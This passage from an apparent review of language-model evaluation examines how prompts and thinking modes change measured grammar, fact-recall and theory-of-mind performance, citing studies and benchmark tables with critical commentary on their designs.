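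Probabilities can also be misleading, because a grammatical sentence may be improbable if it is odd or uses rare words. Comparing sentences that differ in one word reduces this problem, but probability is still not the same as grammaticality. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models may represent grammaticality internally, separately from sentence probability.

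For some abilities, asking the model works better than measuring its probabilities. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". They drew the inference more often when asked than when judged by their probabilities, with a few exceptions among the smaller Flan-T5 models. Scores were highest when the models chose between two numbered readings, but in the design Cho describes the intended reading was always number 1, so a habit of answering "1" would produce the same scores. The test also counts the inference as correct every time, although people draw it much less readily from some words than from others.

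Those who favour making tests easier can reply that people usually get such help too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

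Copying the human instructions isn't always enough. Lewis and Mitchell tried a letter-string prompt that resembled what their participants saw, including a solved example, but all three GPT models did better with a shorter prompt that had no example.

### The gap in newer models

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the two ways of testing grammar in 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences and keeping thinking modes off. They tested base models alongside post-trained versions, which have had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. These are the average accuracies for five of the models:

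| Model | Base, probabilities | Base, asked | Post-trained, probabilities | Post-trained, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6% | 84.4% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 80.5% |

Between generations of similarly sized base models, the gap fell from 11.0 points in Gemma 3 to 1.2 in Gemma 4, and from 9.0 in Qwen 3 to 1.5 in Qwen 3.5. The newer models mainly got better at answering the question, since their probability scores rose by only 1 to 3 points.

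For the post-trained Gemma 4, asking the model about grammar gave a higher score than using its sentence probabilities, largely because post-training lowered the probability score by 9.5 points. Chat training changes which sentences a model is likely to produce, so a chat model's probabilities may no longer be the best measure of its grammatical ability.

Prompting improves accuracy even on the probability test. Adding a short statement before each sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German, raised average accuracy by about 2 points, and by more in languages with little text online. An English version of the statement worked almost as well. In the languages with the least text, all the models scored so close to chance that a demand gap would be hard to detect.

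A prompt can also improve the answers to explicit questions. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a large model explain the relevant grammatical rule and then put the explanation in the prompt before asking for a judgement. Combined with a chain of thought, this cut the average accuracy gap between small and large models from 13.0 to 5.8 points. The gain is a good candidate for recovery when a large model uses its own explanation, but when a small model uses a large model's explanation, some of the gain may come from the information supplied.

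At least one reasoning model still did much better at choosing an answer than at writing one. DeepSeek R1 never solved 69 of the verbal puzzles in *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) that OpenAI's o1 solved. When offered a right and a wrong answer to each, R1 picked the right one 66 times. The researchers infer that R1 had the necessary knowledge but failed to generate the answer. They may be right, but checking whether a word fits a set of clues takes much less searching than finding the word, and the search is much of what makes these puzzles hard.

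## Switching reasoning on and off: recall of stored facts

A model that picks the right answer from a list but can't produce it may have stored the answer without being able to recall it. Questions about single facts are a good test of this because their answers can't be deduced. For example, a model can't work out from the band's name that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It must have learned that fact. If written reasoning helped only by adding serial computation or by linking facts learned separately, it should make little difference on such questions.

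A model with a thinking mode can serve as its own control, because its weights store the same facts whether the mode is on or off. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from how well the model retrieves those facts, how well it infers or guesses answers, or how often it attempts an answer.

### Encoded facts and known facts

To separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't reach, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions about each. They put every question to 13 models from Google and OpenAI eight times with thinking and eight times without. A model's grade on a question is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

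g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A fact counts as *encoded* if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the setting in which the model probably learned it. One task gives the start of the Wikipedia article and stops just before the answer. The other gives the same text but ends with a question. Thinking is off for both. A fact counts as *known* if g is above 0.5 on all four questions given without the article. Two of these are in the same direction as the original sentence, and two are in reverse.

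One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The completion task gives the model a passage that stops at the words "along with bassist". The direct questions ask who the bassist was, and the reverse questions ask which band he formed with those musicians. Suppose a model completes the passage correctly in six of eight attempts. Its grade is 0.75, so it has encoded the fact. It then names Paterson in seven of eight attempts for both direct questions, but names the band in only three of eight for one of the reverse questions. That grade of 0.375 is enough to classify the fact as unknown. If thinking raises all four question grades above 0.5, the model can recall the fact only with thinking.

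The possible results give five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

These are the percentages of facts in each profile for six of the models:

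| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

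Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 couldn't recall 34%. Thinking recovered 58% of these facts in Gemini 3 Pro, 64% in GPT-5, and 40% to 65% across all the models trained to think. These figures are slightly higher than the net effect because they don't subtract the facts that a model recalled without thinking but not with it.

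Thinking rarely helped with facts the models hadn't encoded, making only 5% to 20% of them known. For the strongest models, this figure is based on very few facts, since Gemini 3 Pro failed the encoding test on only about 40. The result for GPT-5 mini is more informative because that model failed the test on about 360. Thinking made 19% of those facts known, compared with 52% of the facts that GPT-5 mini had encoded but couldn't recall directly. This is good evidence that thinking mostly helps models retrieve facts they have already encoded.

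### How far to trust the encoding test

The test may count a fact as stored when the model only inferred it from the passage, because about 100 words of an article narrow down what can come next. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer many answers from the passages. A strong model could infer more. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would measure how much, because it could complete those only by inference.

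A fact also counts as encoded after one success in two tasks, but as known only after four successes out of four. This difference makes recall look worse than it would to someone asking an ordinary question. By the strict definition, GPT-5 without thinking failed to recall 35% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 17% on the direct questions alone.

### Reversed questions and rare facts

A model may be able to name the venue where Oasis played their first gig but not the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. This is called the *reversal curse*. GPT-5 without thinking answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. None did worse in reverse when they could choose from four options. Nine did better on reverse questions than on direct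 ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't always produce the answer in reverse.

Multiple choice doesn't quite show this, because once "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches. It doesn't need an association that runs from the bassist to the band. Thinking could work the same way if the model lists bands and checks each one. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Under either explanation, the model has the information, but the reverse question doesn't elicit it.

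Facts from rarely visited pages show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the least-visited group and 84.6% in the most-visited group. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 percentage points in the least-visited group and 11.3 in the most-visited group.

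Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the question made no reliable difference. None of their 104 comparisons between wordings close to Wikipedia's and conversational ones was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Prompting for a chain of thought helped less than built-in thinking. It recovered about a third of the lost facts in GPT-4.1 and a fifth in Gemma 3 27B, neither of which was trained to think. In the three larger Gemma models, it made a correct answer more likely to appear at least once in eight attempts but less likely to appear consistently. Built-in thinking improved both measures in most of the models trained for it. The benefit may therefore depend on that training, though these models differ in other ways too.

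### Answers that repeated sampling doesn't find

If thinking only makes fairly likely answers more likely, a model without it should catch up given enough attempts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. They sampled 100 answers to each of 1,000 varied questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 template-based questions from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to a given person.

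Pass@k was higher with thinking for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Correct answers that never appeared in 100 attempts without thinking were probably very unlikely, but not necessarily impossible. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would still be missing after 100 attempts about 90% of the time.

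The gains don't seem to come from breaking questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and those labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning didn't benefit more than the rest, though there were too few such questions for a precise comparison.

### "Let me think" in place of reasoning

To find out whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." They repeated it until it was as long as the original and had the model answer again. These are the shares of single attempts that were correct:

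| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Thinking on | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The comparison is rough because the bottom row leaves out a few dozen questions, but meaningless text produced roughly three quarters of the single-attempt gain on SimpleQA-Verified and a larger share on EntityQuestions. Over many attempts, it did clearly worse than real reasoning.

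To test whether the model simply works better with thinking switched on, whatever the reasoning contains, Gekhman and colleagues also tried a single "Let me think." with the setting on. The full-length filler did consistently better than the single sentence, which suggests that the extra computation at those tokens is useful. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose until the filler brought the input to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

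This differs from the early experiments, in which small transformers needed special training to benefit from dots. It is consistent with the theory, because filler allows more parallel computation and recalling a fact may need nothing more. Gemini may also have learned to use filler when it was trained to reason, but some models benefit without that training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what number is 93 more than Mozart's age at death. Placing 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters before the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The benefit levelled off and then shrank when the filler became very long, and Qwen 3 480B didn't improve on addition questions. These questions combine recall with a sum, so the filler may have helped with the addition rather than the recall.

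### Facts that lead to other facts

When reasoning about these questions, Gemini mostly listed candidate answers, mentioned related facts or described searches it would run, although it had no search tool. It rarely made deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call *factual priming*. To test this, they extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. The model then answered again with only the short list of remaining facts to help it.

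The list of facts worked considerably better than filler of similar length, both as ordinary context with thinking off and in place of the reasoning with thinking on. With thinking on, it matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions with far less text. Some facts still mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. Removing every mention of the answer reduced the benefit, but the list still did much better than filler.

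On one question, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. With thinking off, it also answered correctly when given the list with the answer removed, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. Besides bringing related ideas to mind, the list changed the question from which king was tenth to which king came next.

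The model generated all the facts itself, so the gain counts as recovery under this reference's definitions, not as supplied information. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test is similar, but takes the related facts from Wikipedia. Such related facts may be why models can complete a passage about a fact but fail to recall it from a bare question.

The same process can also mislead the model when the facts it states are false. Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search checked every fact in 100 pieces of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the stated facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both invented facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues compared pieces of reasoning about the same question. They plotted the share of correct answers after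 false facts against the share after true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean no difference.

These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the shares rest on as few as ten answers, and the random error in such small samples flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. Inserting false facts into the reasoning would better test whether they cause the errors. In a simulation that kept only reasoning whose facts were all correct, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

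### Why surveys found so little

Sprague and colleagues found that chains of thought helped little on knowledge questions, which is compatible with the recall studies for three reasons. None of the models Sprague and colleagues tested was trained to reason, and prompting seems to recover fewer facts in models without that training. Many of the questions were also multiple choice, so models could recognize the answer instead of recalling it. Finally, an average includes facts that a model recalls anyway and facts it never learned, and thinking can't help much with either. Even in the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested, only about 10% to 20% of facts depended on thinking.

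The measured effect of reasoning also depends on the baseline. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) shows this with two sets of trivia and search-engine questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of models that were already reasoning raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Suppressing their reasoning lowered it by 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 45.2% on the trivia questions without reasoning, 60.1% with it and 61.2% with the added instruction.

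The amount of thinking beyond a modest minimum matters little too. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models more and more time to think about factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a result from information theory:

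I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

Here A is the true answer, R is the model's response, M is the trained model, and I measures how much information one variable gives about another. Longer reasoning can't give the response more information about the true answer than the trained model already contains. If a model has no information about which of 365 days is someone's birthday, the bound implies that it will be wrong at least 88% of the time. The argument assumes that other facts give no clue to the answer. In practice they often do, which may explain some of the cases that Calderon and colleagues classify as inference without encoding.

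It is less clear whether weak or strong models gain more. Gekhman and colleagues report that the weaker of their three models benefited most, but they measured improvement relative to the score without thinking, so the same gain looks larger when the starting score is low. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than one point from reasoning. Very small models store comparatively few facts that thinking could recover.

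### Whether switching thinking off handicaps a model

A model trained to think before every answer might do badly without thinking simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Some of the apparent recovery from turning reasoning on would then only undo the harm caused by turning it off. Ma and Hewitt suppressed reasoning by forcing the models to produce an empty block of thought. GPT-OSS-20B's score on competition mathematics fell from 80.9% to 25.9%, but Olmo-3-7B-Think's fell only from 85.8% to 71.6%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's didn't fall. Mathematics needs written steps, so a drop isn't surprising in itself. The models that kept most of their score may have written their working in the visible answer, in which case the empty block didn't stop them from reasoning.

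Two results suggest that unfamiliarity with answering directly doesn't fully explain why recall is worse with thinking off. Calderon and colleagues gave models the encoding test with thinking off, and the strongest models passed it on nearly every fact, so the setting didn't make them generally incompetent. Gekhman and colleagues compared one "Let me think." with many, keeping thinking on throughout. Neither result shows how much of the ordinary difference between on and off is due to unfamiliarity. A model trained as much to answer directly as to think would be a fairer baseline.

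### Guessing and willingness to answer

A model can also raise its score by attempting questions it would otherwise decline. Zhao and colleagues recorded correct answers, wrong answers and refusals on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They told all the models except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only if they were sure. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

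| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Correct among questions answered, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

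Greater willingness to answer can't explain GPT-5's improvement, because GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. It could explain most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement, because with thinking on, Gemini answered many more questions but was right about as often when it answered. About a third of its extra answers were right, on questions with a huge range of possible answers, so they weren't blind guesses. But Gemini may have been able to give many of those answers with thinking off and declined to.

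Longer reasoning can lead a model to guess wrongly when it would otherwise have declined to answer. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B on SimpleQA, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, the model first generated "maybe in 2005" as the date of a researcher's honour, then invented supporting details and expressed fair confidence in the date, which was wrong.

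A wider spread of guesses can raise pass@k, so it could explain some of Gekhman and colleagues' gains, especially on questions about years. They limited this on EntityQuestions by choosing relations with many possible answers. Guessing is less likely to satisfy Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowing, because the model must usually be right on four questions, two of which have a different answer from the other two. GPT-5 mini's results on facts it hadn't encoded give a rough idea of how much inference and guessing can achieve under that definition. If inference and guessing worked equally well on encoded facts, they would account for 19 of the 52 percentage points that thinking recovered. They could account for more, since a model probably also knows most about the facts it has encoded.

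## Comparing remedies for one failure: reasoning about other minds

When a model misjudges what a character in a story believes, the prompt usually contains all the relevant facts, whereas a model can fail to recall a fact because it never stored it. The difficulty is keeping what the character knows separate from what the reader knows. Researchers have tried several remedies, sometimes on the same model, which makes their effects easier to compare.

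The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Someone moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. A child who names the new place has answered from what they know instead of what the character believes. The story of Anna's keys is a test of this kind.

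*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Michal Kosinski tested models on forty newly written false-belief tasks, which they could not have memorised, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. In one classic story, someone finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed to recognise that the change had removed the false belief.

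### Two early prompts

In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested GPT models on 16 short scenarios. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister later moves them under the bed. The model is asked whether Sarah assumes the shoes are under her dress. GPT-4 got nearly 80% of the answers right when given only the scenario and the question, and 100% when the prompt also included two solved examples with their reasoning and asked for step-by-step thinking. People got 87% right.

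GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from about 50% to 91%. It started low mainly because it often replied that the story didn't give enough information, which counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from giving definite answers more often. Solved examples that had nothing to do with beliefs also helped, which suggests that the examples encouraged reasoning in general. But GPT-4 was tested with these unrelated examples only on the four scenarios it had usually failed.

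Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, designed a prompt specifically for false beliefs, called SimToM. They illustrate it with a story about a latte. A woman fills a cup with whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk. She adds cinnamon, and the customer gets the drink. Which latte does she believe the customer got? An ordinary chain of thought often ends with oat milk and cinnamon, the true contents of the cup. SimToM splits the task into two prompts:

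1. The model receives the whole story and lists the events the woman knows about. The list leaves out the swap.
2. The model receives only that list and the question. It now reads about a woman who pours whole milk and adds cinnamon, so it answers whole milk and cinnamon.

On false-belief questions from ToMi, a set of stories about moved objects, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67% with a plain question, 34% with a chain of thought and 81% with SimToM. GPT-4 scored 26%, 74% and 88% respectively. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. On a second set, BigToM, GPT-4 already scored 89% with a plain question, which left little room to improve.

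The gain depended on hiding the rest of the story from the model. When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into one prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo still had the swap in its context when it answered, and its score on ToMi fell to 59%. Splitting an ordinary chain of thought into two prompts didn't help.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 96% on both sets when people wrote the filtered stories. Wilf and colleagues conclude that better perspective-taking would let models nearly solve these tests. But by removing the swap from the story, people had already done the part that requires theory of mind, and the model only had to report what the text described. The 81% score is better evidence of recovery because the model did its own filtering.

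### From belief to behaviour

A person can know what someone believes and still fail to use that knowledge. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested these abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

- *Mental state:* Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
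- *Behaviour:* Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- *Judgement:* Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer from the setting that Mary can't see inside the can. GPT-4o correctly answered 95.6% of the mental-state questions, 49.5% of the behaviour questions and 15.3% of the judgement questions. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her walk past. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. It made the same prediction after reasoning step by step, because it reasoned as if the neighbour might know about the snake.

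Gu and colleagues then tried several prompts. The reminder put the mental-state question, with the model's own answer to it, before the behaviour or judgement question. Another prompt asked for a chain of thought and added "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
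|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| General chain of thought | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| Chain of thought about awareness | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and chain of thought about awareness | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

Gu and colleagues regard the models' need for such specific guidance as a sign of fragility. The table also shows that the models could answer nearly all the questions once the prompt made them consider awareness. General encouragement to reason helped much less.

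### Reminders, examples and weight updates

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared remedies on three small open models. They used the reminder from SimpleToM, solved examples and brief weight updates. For the updates, they attached a small set of extra weights to the model, trained them for three steps on the solved examples and reset them before the next test. On SimpleToM, the model got one solved example, always a behaviour question about a similar kind of situation. Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

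| Remedy | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Solved example in the prompt | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Weight updates | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and weight updates | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Most of the improvement in behaviour came without changing the weights. Weight updates alone added 8 points, and adding them to the reminder raised the score 6.5 points above the reminder alone.

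The share of the gap recovered depends on the best score Llama could achieve. If that is the 99.4% on mental-state questions, the reminder recovered (63.2 − 28.9) / (99.4 − 28.9) = 0.49 of the gap, and the reminder with updates recovered 0.58. But recognising that Mary is unaware is a different task from predicting what she will do, and there is no independent evidence that Llama could reach 99.4% on prediction.

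The starting score is also a problem because it is well below the 50% that guessing would give. A score this low isn't evidence of ignorance, since reversing every answer would give 71%. Llama usually chose what someone who knew about the mould would do, so part of the rise may come from losing this bias rather than from understanding more. Counting only the improvement above 50%, the reminder recovered (63.2 − 50) / (99.4 − 50) = 0.27 of the gap, and the reminder with updates recovered 0.40.

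The near-perfect mental-state scores may also be misleading. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer to the mental-state question is always "No" and the right judgement is always "Reasonable". A model that always chose the negative answer would score 100% on mental states and 0% on judgement. GPT-OSS-20B scored 100% and 3.1%, close to this pattern. Gu and colleagues reworded the judgement question for three larger models and none scored above 30%, so the low scores are less likely to be due to a particular wording. They left out characters who know the hidden fact because a model could answer correctly about them just by knowing the facts itself. Matched pairs of stories would avoid that problem, as Ullman's transparent bag did.

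Llama's judgement scores also depend heavily on the test method. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options, whereas Gu and colleagues had models name an option. When asked to name an option, the same model scored 88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement, and the reminder lowered its judgement score to 27.2% instead of raising it. The reminder improved Llama's behaviour predictions in both studies, so that result is more secure.

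### How much the reminder gives away

The reminder consists of a question from the people who wrote the test and the model's own answer, "No". The answer adds no outside knowledge, but the question identifies which character and which fact matter. An assistant in ordinary use would have to work that out itself.

Gu and colleagues' other prompts help separate these contributions. Telling three large models to consider everyone's mental state changed their behaviour scores by between −2 and +6 points. Telling them to think about what each person was or wasn't aware of, without naming a person or a fact, raised the scores by 19 to 25 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from directing attention to awareness. These models could usually predict the action when the belief was in their context, but they often failed to consider the belief without being told to.

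This counts as recovery of the step from belief to behaviour, but the model needed the prompt to take that step. A hint about awareness may also just push a model towards choosing what an uninformed person would do, which is always the right answer in SimpleToM. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with the car-wash puzzle, where a model could appear to notice a hidden requirement just by favouring the cautious answer.

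### Why solved examples help

The solved example improved Llama's behaviour predictions but nearly halved its judgement score. Qwen2.5-7B also rose on behaviour, from 50.7% to 60.5%, and fell on judgement, from 74.0% to 45.4%. This may be because the example showed the models which action to expect, but not how to decide whether an action was reasonable. GPT-OSS-20B's judgement score instead rose from 3.1% to 26.8%, and to 42.2% when the example came from a different kind of situation. All three scores are below chance, so the gains may reflect a weaker bias rather than better judgement.

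Saxena and colleagues also used three longer tests. HiToM asks what one character thinks another thinks, OpenToM asks what a character would infer from events, and DynToM follows changing mental states through five scenes. In HiToM and OpenToM, the solved examples were questions about the same story, so their answers could reveal facts the model needed. Saxena and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with examples from other stories, which gave these overall scores:

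| Test | Llama: none | Llama: same story or kind | Llama: other | Qwen: none | Qwen: same story or kind | Qwen: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 51.5% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 69.4% | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| HiToM | 41.4% | 60.3% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 60.6% | 48.2% |
| OpenToM | 42.5% | 56.4% | 48.5% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 42.3% |
| DynToM | 19.7% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 39.9% | 39.2% |

On HiToM, examples from the same story raised Llama's score by 19 points, but examples from other stories raised it by only 1, so most of the gain probably came from information about the particular story. The gain from weight updates may have the same source. Training on the solved questions raised Llama's score by 13 points, while training on the story text without the answers made no difference.

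On DynToM, the source of the examples made little difference, so the gain is more likely to be recovery. But the scores stayed low. In one story, a business analyst suspects hotel guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later catches an employee altering inventory records. The model has to say how the analyst's belief changed over the five scenes. With seven or eight options, guessing would score about 14%, and GPT-OSS-20B never beat that by more than a fraction of a point.

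Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a table of the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. With this table, Qwen scored 42.2% overall, Llama 22.0% and GPT-OSS-20B 14.5%. The models had trouble answering questions about change even when they had the correct states, so failure to identify each state can't be the whole problem.

Two of the other comparisons are less informative than their names suggest. The "chain-of-thought" prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the software compared the options before the model could write any reasoning. The version of SimToM left the full story in the second prompt, although the original was effective because it hid the story. Its mixed results, with gains of 5 to 6 points on OpenToM for two models and almost none on HiToM, are therefore weak evidence about Wilf and colleagues' method.

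### Reasoning effort on nested beliefs

Written reasoning should be most useful when a story requires many updates, as the stories in HiToM do. In one, five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves, followed by Lucas. Finally, Alexander puts it back in the suitcase. Jacob thinks the pepper is in the bottle because he left before Lily moved it. Lily saw him leave, so she thinks that he thinks it is in the bottle. HiToM's hardest questions nest four beliefs, and each question has 15 possible answers.

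Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on HiToM, on conversations from ToMATO and on a broad collection called ToMBench. Reasoning models did better than their counterparts on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, with mixed results on HiToM. The two Qwen3 models give the cleanest comparison, since each ran with thinking off and on:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
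|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

More reasoning effort appeared to lower scores on HiToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest, while effort made little difference on the other two tests. Gong and colleagues call this a collapse of slow thinking. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on HiToM were also concentrated in very long responses, although, as with other tests, hard questions may cause both the length and the errors.

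A limit on output could explain much of this pattern. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. That is a little over 8,000 characters, at about four characters per token, and R1's errors on HiToM peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. A response cut off mid-reasoning would contain no final answer and would presumably count as wrong. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have made o3 reach it more often.

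Stopping the reasoning early gave results that fit this explanation. When Gong and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They also stopped models that kept writing "wait", a sign that the model is reconsidering, which raised another model's score from 57.1% to 70.1%. Both methods may have prevented unproductive reasoning, but they also ensured that the model gave an answer. Rerunning the test with a much higher limit would show which effect matters more.

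Cut-off answers can't account for every error. Gong and colleagues read some of the failed reasoning and found real mistakes, such as changing a character's belief after that character had left the room. But until someone repeats the test with a longer limit on answers, o3's drop in performance is weak evidence that thinking longer makes a model worse at understanding beliefs.

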